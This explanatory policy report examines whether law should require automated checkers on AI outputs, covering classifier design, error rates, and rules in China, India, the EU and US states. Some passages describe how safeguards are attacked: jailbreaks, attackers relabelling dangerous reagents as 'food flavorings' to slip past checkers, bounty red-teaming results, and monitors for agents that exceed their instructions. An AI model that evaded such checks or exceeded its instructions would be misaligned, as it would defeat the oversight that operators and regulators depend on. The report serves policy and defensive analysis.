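# Should law require automated checker models on the outputs of deployed AI?

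## What is an automated checker, and what could a law require of it?

Many companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and other services built on artificial intelligence (AI) use a second automated system, called a checker, to read the model's output before it reaches the user or while the model is still writing it. The checker can block the output, alter it or flag it. The industry also calls checkers guardrails, safety classifiers, monitors or moderation filters. Some checkers also inspect what goes into the model, or what the model does with software tools.

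Companies first adopted checkers largely by choice, but US states have since begun to regulate chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states this year. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws already passed commonly address crisis protocols and safeguards for minors. A provider can hardly meet such duties across millions of conversations without software that reads them.

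The dispute is whether the law should go further and require checking itself. Supporters say that a separate check catches harmful output that a model produces despite its training, and that firms under competitive pressure will skimp on checking unless the law requires it. Opponents argue that checkers miss too much, block lawful output and give people a reason to stop being careful.

### One request from start to finish

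Suppose a student asks a homework app how botulinum toxin stops a muscle from contracting. Any physiology course covers this, but it is close to a subject that AI companies heavily restrict. The app belongs to a small company and runs on a larger company's AI model. Whoever offers a product or service built on a model is the deployer, and whoever trains the model is the developer. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

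An input classifier reads the request before the main model starts writing. A classifier is a checker that sorts content into categories, such as permitted and forbidden. It often reads more than the user's message. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for its Fable 5 models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger a block.

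If the request passes, the main model produces its answer in tokens, or word fragments, and most chat services show the text as it appears. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, explains that a check at the end comes too late because the user has already read the text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one remedy, a checker that labels each token as the main model produces it. Such a checker has to judge a sentence without knowing how it ends, a problem that *FreoStream* (2026) formalizes. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that judging fragments leads to unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms. Its own design waits for each sentence to finish, checks it while the model continues writing, and releases only the sentences that pass.

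OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate layout. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The text then resumes or stops for good. Every conversation also goes through a two-tier system. A fast classifier checks only whether the subject is a guarded one (biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity). If it is, a slower model that reasons about the content places the answer in a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. The first tier would presumably flag the student's question, and the second would allow the answer.

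Using two tiers reduces computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested at Anthropic in which the first-stage model was about a third the size of the second and sent it roughly a tenth of all traffic. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so a small and fairly weak model is good enough there. The researchers also found it important to check the answer together with the question, because attackers had persuaded models to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a checker that sees only the answer.

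The service can then release the answer, block it, alter it, get another answer from elsewhere, or refer the case to a person. For example, when a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps by default run the request again on a less capable model and tell the user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives an example of human review from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorised employees assess some of the content that automated classifiers have flagged. Few students would wait for human review, which the Forum describes as slow and hard to scale.

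### How a checker differs from safety training

Developers also train the main model to refuse certain requests. They show it examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, and this changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These refusals are the model's own output. A checker acts on the model's inputs and outputs without changing its parameters.

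An example from June 2026 shows that safeguards can be separate from the model. Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block work in high-risk areas. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

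Developers acknowledge that safety training alone is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it, and that jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around refusals, can defeat it without further training. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that "we do not rely solely on this training for safety". The newer Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for the classifiers to handle. For biology, OpenAI trains the classifiers separately from the model's refusals, hoping that the two will not fail on the same prompts.

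The location of each layer also matters to lawmakers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The download includes the model's safety training but not a checker that runs on the developer's servers. Whoever runs the model can choose whether to add their own checker.

### The main kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares text with a list of forbidden words or patterns and flags any match. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, along with classifiers and human review, to detect child sexual abuse material. Lists are quick and give the same result every time, but they don't take context into account. A list that blocks "botulinum" also blocks answers to a student studying the toxin.

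A trained classifier learns the boundary from labelled examples. The type that needs the least computation is the linear probe, which Cunningham and colleagues use as their first stage. It takes the main model's activations, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, each new version of the main model generally needs a newly trained probe.

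A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to classify another model's inputs or outputs. A well-known example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Another is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy. But OpenAI concedes in its technical report that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

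A verifier checks only whether an output follows a rule, agrees with a source or meets a formal specification. Meta's CodeShield scans code written by a language model for known insecure patterns, such as weak cryptographic functions. A verifier for legal research would check whether each case cited in a draft brief exists. Neither can determine whether the code does what the customer wanted or whether the brief is good.

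The newest kind of checker monitors actions. It watches agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and may cause harm through what they do, such as deleting a database, rather than through what they write. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the agent's written reasoning and its actions, looking for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, such as by moving sensitive data without authorisation. The monitor can pause the task, and in some products it asks the user to review what happened before the agent resumes. It runs while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it steps in. OpenAI does not provide this monitoring for Astra in Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces.

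### Scores, thresholds and four measures of error

Most classifiers produce a score, and the system flags whatever scores at or above a threshold that someone has chosen. *PGuard* computes a score for each category of risk at each token and compares it with the threshold for that category. The deployer decides whether a flag leads to a report, an interruption or an attempt to steer the answer elsewhere. In their early tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the checker would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

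Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden outputs, but also more permitted ones. Suppose a service produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are forbidden, and its checker has a threshold of 0.5.

| | Checker flags | Checker lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outputs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Permitted outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of outputs, before any checking, that are forbidden, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of forbidden outputs that the checker lets through, here 2 in 20, or 10%. Engineers more often quote recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted outputs that the checker wrongly flags, here 49 in 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are forbidden, here 18 in 67, or 27%. Nearly three in four flags are therefore wrong, even though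 the checker flags only one in twenty permitted outputs, because permitted outputs are so much more common than forbidden ones.

Moving the threshold on the same 1,000 outputs might give this:

| Threshold | Forbidden outputs missed | Permitted outputs flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 98 | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49 | 10% | 5% | 27% |
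| 0.8 | 6 | 10 | 30% | 1% | 58% |

The right row depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For weapons-related subjects, the developers have strongly preferred false alarms to misses. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card states that the company prioritized high recall over precision. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the checks on Fable 5 as "deliberately conservative", and at launch they blocked almost every biology question.

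A better checker can partly avoid the trade-off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology content, retrained the classifier on new data and cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own testing. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have cut the blocks, but it would have let more of the dangerous requests through. Retraining changes the scores so that those of harmless and harmful requests overlap less. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

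Two further points about the numbers matter for anyone who wants to write them into law. The first concerns precision, which depends on the base rate as much as on the checker. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

If the same checker, at the same 0.5 threshold, were used on a service where one output in 1,000 is forbidden, its precision would drop from 27% to just under 2%. The checker's score is also not a reliable probability. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing guard models as overconfident and shows that moving the phrase "credit card details" to another place in a prompt can flip the verdict. A statutory threshold of 0.5 would therefore set different requirements for different products.

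### Five forms a law could take

A design mandate is a legal duty to use a specified kind of technology. For example, a statute might require every chatbot open to minors to run a classifier for self-harm content on its outputs. An inspector can easily check that the classifier is installed, but a deployer could set its threshold at 0.99, flag almost nothing and still comply.

A performance standard specifies the result a checker must achieve, but not how to achieve it. For example, it might allow at most one in a hundred forbidden outputs to reach the user. It would also need a limit on false positives, because a service that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, and a set of test cases with agreed labels. New York's new law on companion chatbots is similar but blunter. It prohibits a dozen defined "unsafe" features in conversations with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on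 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), rather than allowing a certain percentage of violations.

A duty to assess and reduce risk requires a firm to study the hazards of its product, choose safeguards and be able to defend its choice. Levy again gives an example, a California law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risk to children, show what they did about it and submit to an independent audit. The safeguards will often include a checker, but only where the firm's own analysis calls for one.

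A safe harbour shields from liability anyone who meets stated conditions, such as a firm whose checker passes a published test. Firms don't have to run a checker, but if the possible damages are large enough, few will want to go without the protection, which makes the safe harbour closer to a mandate in practice.

The last form, liability for harm alone, sets no rule about checkers, so each firm decides how much checking is worth the cost. If someone is harmed and sues, a missing or badly configured checker may become evidence of carelessness. A single statute can combine several of these forms. For example, a law that requires a risk assessment may well impose liability for a bad one.

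### Who could bear the duty

The developer knows the model best and has access to its internals, which a probe needs to read activations and which a deployer renting a closed model lacks. The deployer knows the users and the purpose, which matters because a threshold that suits a homework app for twelve-year-olds would make a toxicology lab's assistant useless. California's Adam's Law places its duty on the operator of a chatbot, who must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

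Developers and deployers already split the work. Anthropic's own apps switch to a weaker model by default after a block, but companies that build on Fable 5 through its programming interface have to set up the switch themselves. Developers also have limited information about deployers' customers. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it can be hard to know whether a request for dangerous biological information comes from a company using its interface or from one of that company's users, and it introduced an identifier so that deployers could tell their users apart.

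Cloud hosts, which sell access to other firms' models on their own machines, could also carry the duty, and Microsoft's reviewers show that a host can do some of the checking. But hosts may receive checker updates late. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, its own products received the new version first, with the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. An app store inspects an app before listing it but does not see the conversations, so it could realistically do no more than demand proof that a checker exists.

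Each of these duties is harder to assign for open-weight models. A law could require the developer to publish a checker with the model's parameters, and require businesses that deploy the model to use the checker. But when someone runs the model on their own computer, there is no deployer, host or app store between them and the output.

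## Which laws already require checks on AI outputs?

Several jurisdictions already require companies to check what their AI systems read or produce, and they differ mostly in how much choice they give companies over the method. A Chinese national standard prescribes keyword lists and classification models. Indian rules call for technical measures, such as automated tools. The European Union requires effective safeguards and gives filtering as an example. Twelve US states require chatbot companies to detect users in crisis but don't specify a method. None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate for a checker, and a well-trained model with no separate checker could arguably satisfy most of them.

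### China: prescribed filters and a pass rate

In April 2025, China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its Standardization Administration issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect that November. It applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public through an app or a programming interface, whether or not they trained the model. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with other companies, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

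Section 6.5 requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect illegal or "unhealthy" user input, and to announce that users who repeatedly enter such input will face measures such as suspension. Providers also need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The keyword list, described in an appendix, should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks to "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination.

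Section 6.7 of the standard explicitly requires a check on the outputs of models that run on the user's own device. The product must include a security module that reviews generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries", keeps logs and updates its keyword lists whenever the device is online. This is presumably because the conversations never reach the provider's servers. Shipping the checker with the product partly solves the problem of models that run outside any company's reach. But the standard covers only those who provide a service to the public, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no such duty.

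For models on the provider's own servers, the standard has no matching clause that requires an output filter. Instead, section 5.2 requires at least 90% of the model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. These include inciting subversion, infringing intellectual property and, for services such as medical information, gross factual error. The pass rate applies to "original content that is directly output by the model", before any other processing, so a model that scores 85% fails even if the provider adds a good filter.

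An appendix sets out how to measure this. The assessor needs three banks of questions, refreshed at least monthly, and tests the model on a random sample from each.

| Test | Size of question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of raw output | at least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | at least 1,000 | at least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
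| Questions the model should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

For the first test, the assessor judges the model's answers once with human readers and once with technical means such as keywords and classification models, and the model has to reach 90% both times. So under the Chinese rules, a checker can be used to test a model as well as to filter its outputs.

The third test stops a model from passing by refusing everything. Its questions must touch on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refuses whenever one of these subjects comes up will fail. Lawmakers elsewhere could require both a safety test and a refusal test without adopting China's list of forbidden content, which includes "harming the national image".

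The 90% threshold allows up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. Chance can also move the measured rate by about two percentage points in either direction, so a model whose true rate is 89% would pass on a single sample about one time in six. The threshold does not measure how often a service gives bad answers in ordinary use, because the test questions concentrate on the listed risks and most users ask about other things.

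The assessor examines the filters much less closely. To check the detection of user input, the assessor reads the provider's technical documents to see whether a mechanism exists and interviews the monitoring staff about their duties. For on-device models, the assessor confirms that the module can review content, keep logs and receive updates. No test measures how much forbidden material the filters catch. A provider could comply by using 10,000 well-chosen keywords that miss nearly every paraphrase, which is the usual weakness of a design mandate.

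*China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, a tracker entry, lists the document as a "recommended national standard", but a company that needs its filing accepted has little reason to treat it as optional. According to its introduction, the standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the authorities' work on filing and registration. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, which the law archive ETO AGORA holds as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. That document tells providers going through the filing procedure to assess their own safety by its methods and submit the report.

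The standard itself sets no fines. But China's Interim Measures of 2023, the regulation behind the filing system, hold providers responsible for generated content as if they had produced it themselves. This gives providers a strong reason to filter outputs even where the standard doesn't require it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese AI companies.

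### India: automated tools against synthetic media

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended its 2021 rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, as the legal news site Bar and Bench (2026) reported. The official text is notification G.S.R. 120(E) in the Gazette of India, as corrected by the ministry's *Corrigenda* (2026) of 26 February, which added a missing reference to the penal code in a passage that had cited only the code of criminal procedure.

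The amendment requires intermediaries to take technical measures, "including automated tools", against unlawful synthetic media. In Indian law, an intermediary is a company that stores or carries other people's information, such as a social network. The duty also covers services that let users create such media, so it can apply both to the company whose tool makes a deepfake and to the platform where someone posts it.

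The new duty applies only to "synthetically generated information". The definition, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, covers audio, images and video that appear real and depict a person or event in a way that people would probably take for genuine. It doesn't cover AI-written text, so the duty applies to a voice-cloning app but not to a chatbot that gives dangerous written advice. The rules also exclude routine editing, accessibility tools and technical corrections made in good faith.

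India's wording is looser than China's because the word "including" makes automated tools one acceptable measure among several, and the rule sets no threshold, test or error rate. In practice, large platforms will still need automated tools.

The sanction is indirect. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, provided that they exercise due diligence, so a company that neglects this duty risks losing the protection. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* says that a company doesn't lose it by removing content in accordance with the rules. Since a company risks its protection by missing unlawful media but not by removing too much under the rules, its lawyer would probably advise setting a low threshold for removal.

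### The European Union: safeguards that have to work

An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It followed an international outcry over Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Users had been able to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

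In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The main duty falls on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever puts an AI system on the market under its own name. A small company that builds an image app on someone else's model is therefore a provider. "Deployers" are organisations and professionals that use a system in their work, and the Act prohibits them only from using one for the purpose of making such material.

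For providers, the law bans a system outright if its purpose is to make the prohibited material. It bans a general-purpose image generator only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and if the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse. It is highly foreseeable that someone will try to make a fake nude image of a classmate with a popular image generator, so the company's legal position will depend on its safeguards, which can include output checkers.

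The article doesn't list the safeguards, but Recital 12 gives examples, such as data cleaning, refusal training, output controls, runtime prompt guardrails, "content classification and filtering mechanisms", usage restrictions and abuse detection. Recitals are part of the law's explanatory preamble, and they guide interpretation but aren't binding. Some of the measures are checkers, others change the model itself, and providers may choose their own mix. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

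This performance standard has no numerical target, and its two formulations differ slightly. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recital, a sufficient reduction would be enough. The difference matters because any classifier with a usable threshold will always miss some of the material. Because the standard refers to the state of the art, it also rises as other companies' filters improve, so a safeguard that was adequate at launch may be inadequate a year later if left unchanged.

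The definition of the prohibited material is hard to turn into a classifier. A checker would have to decide whether an image shows intimate parts, whether it looks realistic, whether the person is identifiable and whether that person consented, which the image can't show. According to the recital, providers of systems intended to make intimate material should therefore distribute them in a way that lets the provider reliably collect and demonstrate consent. Editing tools are allowed to change the background of an existing intimate picture but not to expose more of the body, and a checker can't tell these edits apart without comparing the uploaded picture with the result.

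Providers of general image generators could more simply block all realistic nudity. That would probably satisfy the ban but go well beyond it, because the recital expressly excludes nude images that depict nobody identifiable, non-realistic artistic nudes, and medical or clothing try-on applications where the person has consented. The text of the ban is "closely tailored", as the legislators describe it, but companies may respond with much broader filters.

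Generating child sexual abuse material to test whether a filter catches it would normally be a crime. Under Recital 13, however, the prohibition should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) where a defence exists under national law.

The fines, among the largest in this field, can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two, which may be only a few thousand euros for a start-up. Many nudification apps may come from small operators, for whom removal from the market could matter more than the fine.

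National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the ban (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The Commission is asking Google, Apple and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban addresses providers and deployers, so these questions suggest that the Commission also sees a role for app stores and social networks. The meaning of "adequate" is still unsettled, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

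The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers even more choice over safeguards. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Measure 5.1 requires signatories to adopt appropriate safety mitigations that hold up under attack. It lists filtering inputs and outputs only as an example, alongside measures such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A developer that reached the same level of safety without a checker would comply. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

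The code has had more weight since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An enforcer who finds a serious failure will probably ask why the developer left out a safeguard that the code suggests, so an example in the code can end up working rather like a default.

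The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky notes that the grace period for systems on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December. Complying requires software that alters every covered output, but the software doesn't check whether the output is permitted, so this labelling duty is not a mandate for checkers.

### The United States: detecting a user in crisis

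None of the twelve American state companion-chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues compare specifies a technology for checking outputs. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most cover only bots with human-like features that keep up a relationship over several conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes and other narrow functions.

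All twelve require operators to have a protocol that detects when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers them to crisis services. The laws usually make this a condition for offering the chatbot in the state at all. Beyond this common core they differ:

| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Detect expressions of self-harm and refer the user to help | all twelve |
| Escalate when signs of crisis are repeated or severe | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
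| Use clinical best practices when a user remains suicidal after a referral | Oregon |
| Use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation | California, Hawaii |
| Give minors additional protection | all except New York and Rhode Island |
| Make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age | Colorado; Georgia, where proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content |

Several states also require detection of other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence to others and eating disorders. A classifier needs a separate definition and labelled examples for each one, because a message about skipping lunch, for example, may be a sign of an eating disorder or of a busy day.

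The detection duty mainly concerns what the user writes, so these laws primarily require a check on inputs. They also require the chatbot to give the user a referral, rather than to block content. California's SB 243 applies to outputs more directly. As enacted in 2025, it requires both a referral and a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. An input filter would flag a teenager who writes about wanting to die, but it would miss a chatbot that raises the subject itself or encourages the teenager three messages later.

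The laws' common wording does not require a separate system. An operator could train its main model to recognise a crisis and offer a hotline number, use a keyword list, or run a guard model on every message. All three are protocols that detect something, but they could differ enormously in what they miss. Oregon's clinical standard covers the additional intervention after a referral has failed, not the initial detection. Only the requirement in Hawaii's law and California's SB 243 to use evidence-based methods bears on how well an operator must recognise suicidal thoughts, and it sets no maximum miss rate.

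The rules for minors come closer to a duty to filter outputs. They generally require "reasonable measures" to block sexually explicit content and to prevent the bot from manipulating children emotionally or rewarding them for staying online. Detecting explicit content is a familiar task for classifiers. Emotional manipulation is much harder to detect, because a checker that reads one output at a time can't distinguish a harmless friendly sentence from the same sentence used after a month of discouraging a child from talking to adults.

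Most of the states apply these protections when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. New York was an exception in the comparison, but its separate new law on "unsafe" chatbot features now covers children. Under California's Adam's Law, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages may end up applying a checker with a strict threshold to adults too.

Connecticut instead forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, and it lists more of these than other states do. The EU's nudification ban also uses foreseeability, but it exempts general-purpose products with adequate safeguards. Connecticut's wording, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, focuses on what the bot can do, so it is unclear whether a bot is still "capable of" producing harmful content if the underlying model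 can produce it but a filter stops nearly all of it. An operator would argue that the bot is the whole product, including the filter, but a prosecutor could point to the conversations that got through. Until this is settled, the cautious course is to keep minors out, which doesn't require a checker.

Some provisions restrict particular statements. Washington requires operators to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whoever the user is. Several states forbid operators from programming or allowing a bot to present itself as a mental health professional, and at least eight other state laws impose similar limits on bots that offer mental health services. Colorado's rule also covers other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. These rules are easier than most to check automatically, because a classifier can recognise a claim such as "I am a licensed therapist"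 without knowing much about the user. But role-play and indirect claims would still be hard to classify.

Penalties vary by state. Under SB 243 as enacted, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's AI companion law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. Nine of the twelve laws have yet to take effect, so there is little enforcement to learn from. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, which Tobey and colleagues expect may shape enforcement. Such rules could eventually add technical requirements to a bare duty to detect, without any change to the statute.

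Congress has not enacted a comparable duty. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, compares three frontier AI proposals that were under discussion at the beginning of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of these main provisions requires filtering or monitoring of outputs. They address whether a model should be available and who is liable for harm, though a regulator that can refuse approval could require a checker as a condition.

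### The requirements side by side

| Jurisdiction and rule | Named technology | Required result | Duty-bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Keywords and classification models on user inputs; keyword libraries or similar on the outputs of on-device models | 90% of sampled raw model output free of 31 risks; no figure for the filters | Provider of a generative AI service to the public |
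| India, IT Rules amendment of February 2026 | Automated tools, as one kind of technical measure | Prevention of unlawful synthetic audio, images and video; no figure | Intermediaries |
| EU, nudification ban | None in the article; the recital lists classification and filtering among other examples | Reliable prevention of the prohibited material, and correction of misuse | Company that puts the AI system on the market |
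| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Input and output filtering, as an example | Appropriate mitigations that hold up under attack | Developers of the most capable models that sign the code |
| Twelve US states, crisis protocols | None | Detection of self-harm expressions and referral to help; no figure | Chatbot operator |
| Connecticut, rule for minors | None | No bot that is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions | Chatbot operator |
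| US Congress, three proposals (not law) | None in the main provisions | Evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models | Mainly developers of frontier models |

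## How accurate are checkers when they screen millions of outputs?

None of these laws limits how often a checker may err. The best published results come from Anthropic's checkers for weapons-related content. Testers found one serious way around the latest version in about 198,000 attempts, and that version refuses about one real query in 2,000. But when forbidden outputs are very rare, even a checker this good flags far more permitted outputs than forbidden ones.

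### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules on what is forbidden and permitted. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the first version on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The checker raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

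Cunningham and colleagues, who built the successor, write that these drawbacks limited the first version's practical use. In their final design, a linear probe reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a guard model. The system then decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. An earlier design, in which a small guard model screened for a larger one, had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single guard model, partly through other engineering improvements. The probe design cut it by a further factor of about eight. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate guard model needs about 8 billion.

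To test each design, Anthropic offered bounties to red-teamers who found a single method of getting detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of criteria. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

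| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost of the checker (first design = 100%) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard model | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

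The drop in cost is the most solid of these results. If the first version's 23.7% overhead still held for newer models, the latest design would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. A company with access to the model's internals, which the probe needs, could then hardly object to a mandate because of computing cost.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. Their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

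The security figures are based on very few successful attacks. With one success in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is from almost zero to about one in 36,000, which includes the first design's rate of one in 53,000. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series. In roughly 1,700 hours, no tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final design. But experts outside the bounty programme found such methods against the design with two guard models, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

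A vulnerability rate also differs from a miss rate because people who want forbidden output can reuse and share any method that works. The paper's closest figure to a miss rate comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers whose work the researchers had kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and fewer succeeded when it was combined with a guard model. The researchers chose the weights for that combination on the same test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though equal weights did almost as well.

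Such tests used to need hundreds of people. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has since built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the bounty participants together, and Anthropic recorded that goal as completed in October. If the system works as well as the company believes, a regulator could require a new test after every checker update, which would have been impractical when each test took months of human effort.

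An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so a rate of 0.05% across all traffic could mean constant refusals for a microbiologist and none for anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guard models did. At launch, the checks on Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question, which would barely raise the average over all users. A legal limit on false positives would therefore have to specify which users or subjects it applies to.

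### OpenAI's safeguards and an outside test

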